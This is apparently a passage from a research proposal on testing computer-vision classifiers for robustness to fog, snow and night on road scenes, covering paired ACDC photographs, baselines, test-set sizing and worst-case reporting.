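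Each bad-weather photograph also needs a clear one from the same place. ACDC includes these clear photographs, and *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses them to adapt networks to bad weather. However, the traffic can still differ between two photographs of the same place. Shapiro and colleagues' detectors scored higher on ACDC's fog photographs than on its clear ones, because the clear ones contain more small and difficult objects. Traffic signs are easier to compare because they stay in place.

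The generator's training photographs should come from different towns and cameras than the test photographs. Otherwise the classifier could score well because the generator learned how one camera records darkness. The baselines should use the same data and the same number of weight updates. If the generator learns from 5,000 unlabelled photographs of snow, another classifier should also train on them, for example by using its own confident predictions as labels. Other classifiers should train on 100, 500 and 2,000 labelled photographs of real snow to show how many the generator replaces.

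The test set would have to be large. For two independently tested classifiers with accuracy near 70%, it takes about 4,000 photographs to measure the difference between them to within two points. Four conditions at five severity levels would then require 80,000. Testing both classifiers on the same photographs reduces the number, because they will agree on most of them, but building the test set would still be far more work than running a script that adds snow to existing images.

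The results should include the average over realistic weather and the lowest score among the conditions and severity levels. In Shapiro and colleagues' experiment, the network trained only on clear photographs averaged 74.2% over the four bad conditions but scored 57.8% at night. Night was also the hardest condition for *LiDSeg* (2026), which trains first on rendered weather and then on real ACDC labels. If searching for difficult conditions is worthwhile for real roads, MAT should beat MDA on the lowest score without losing much on the average.
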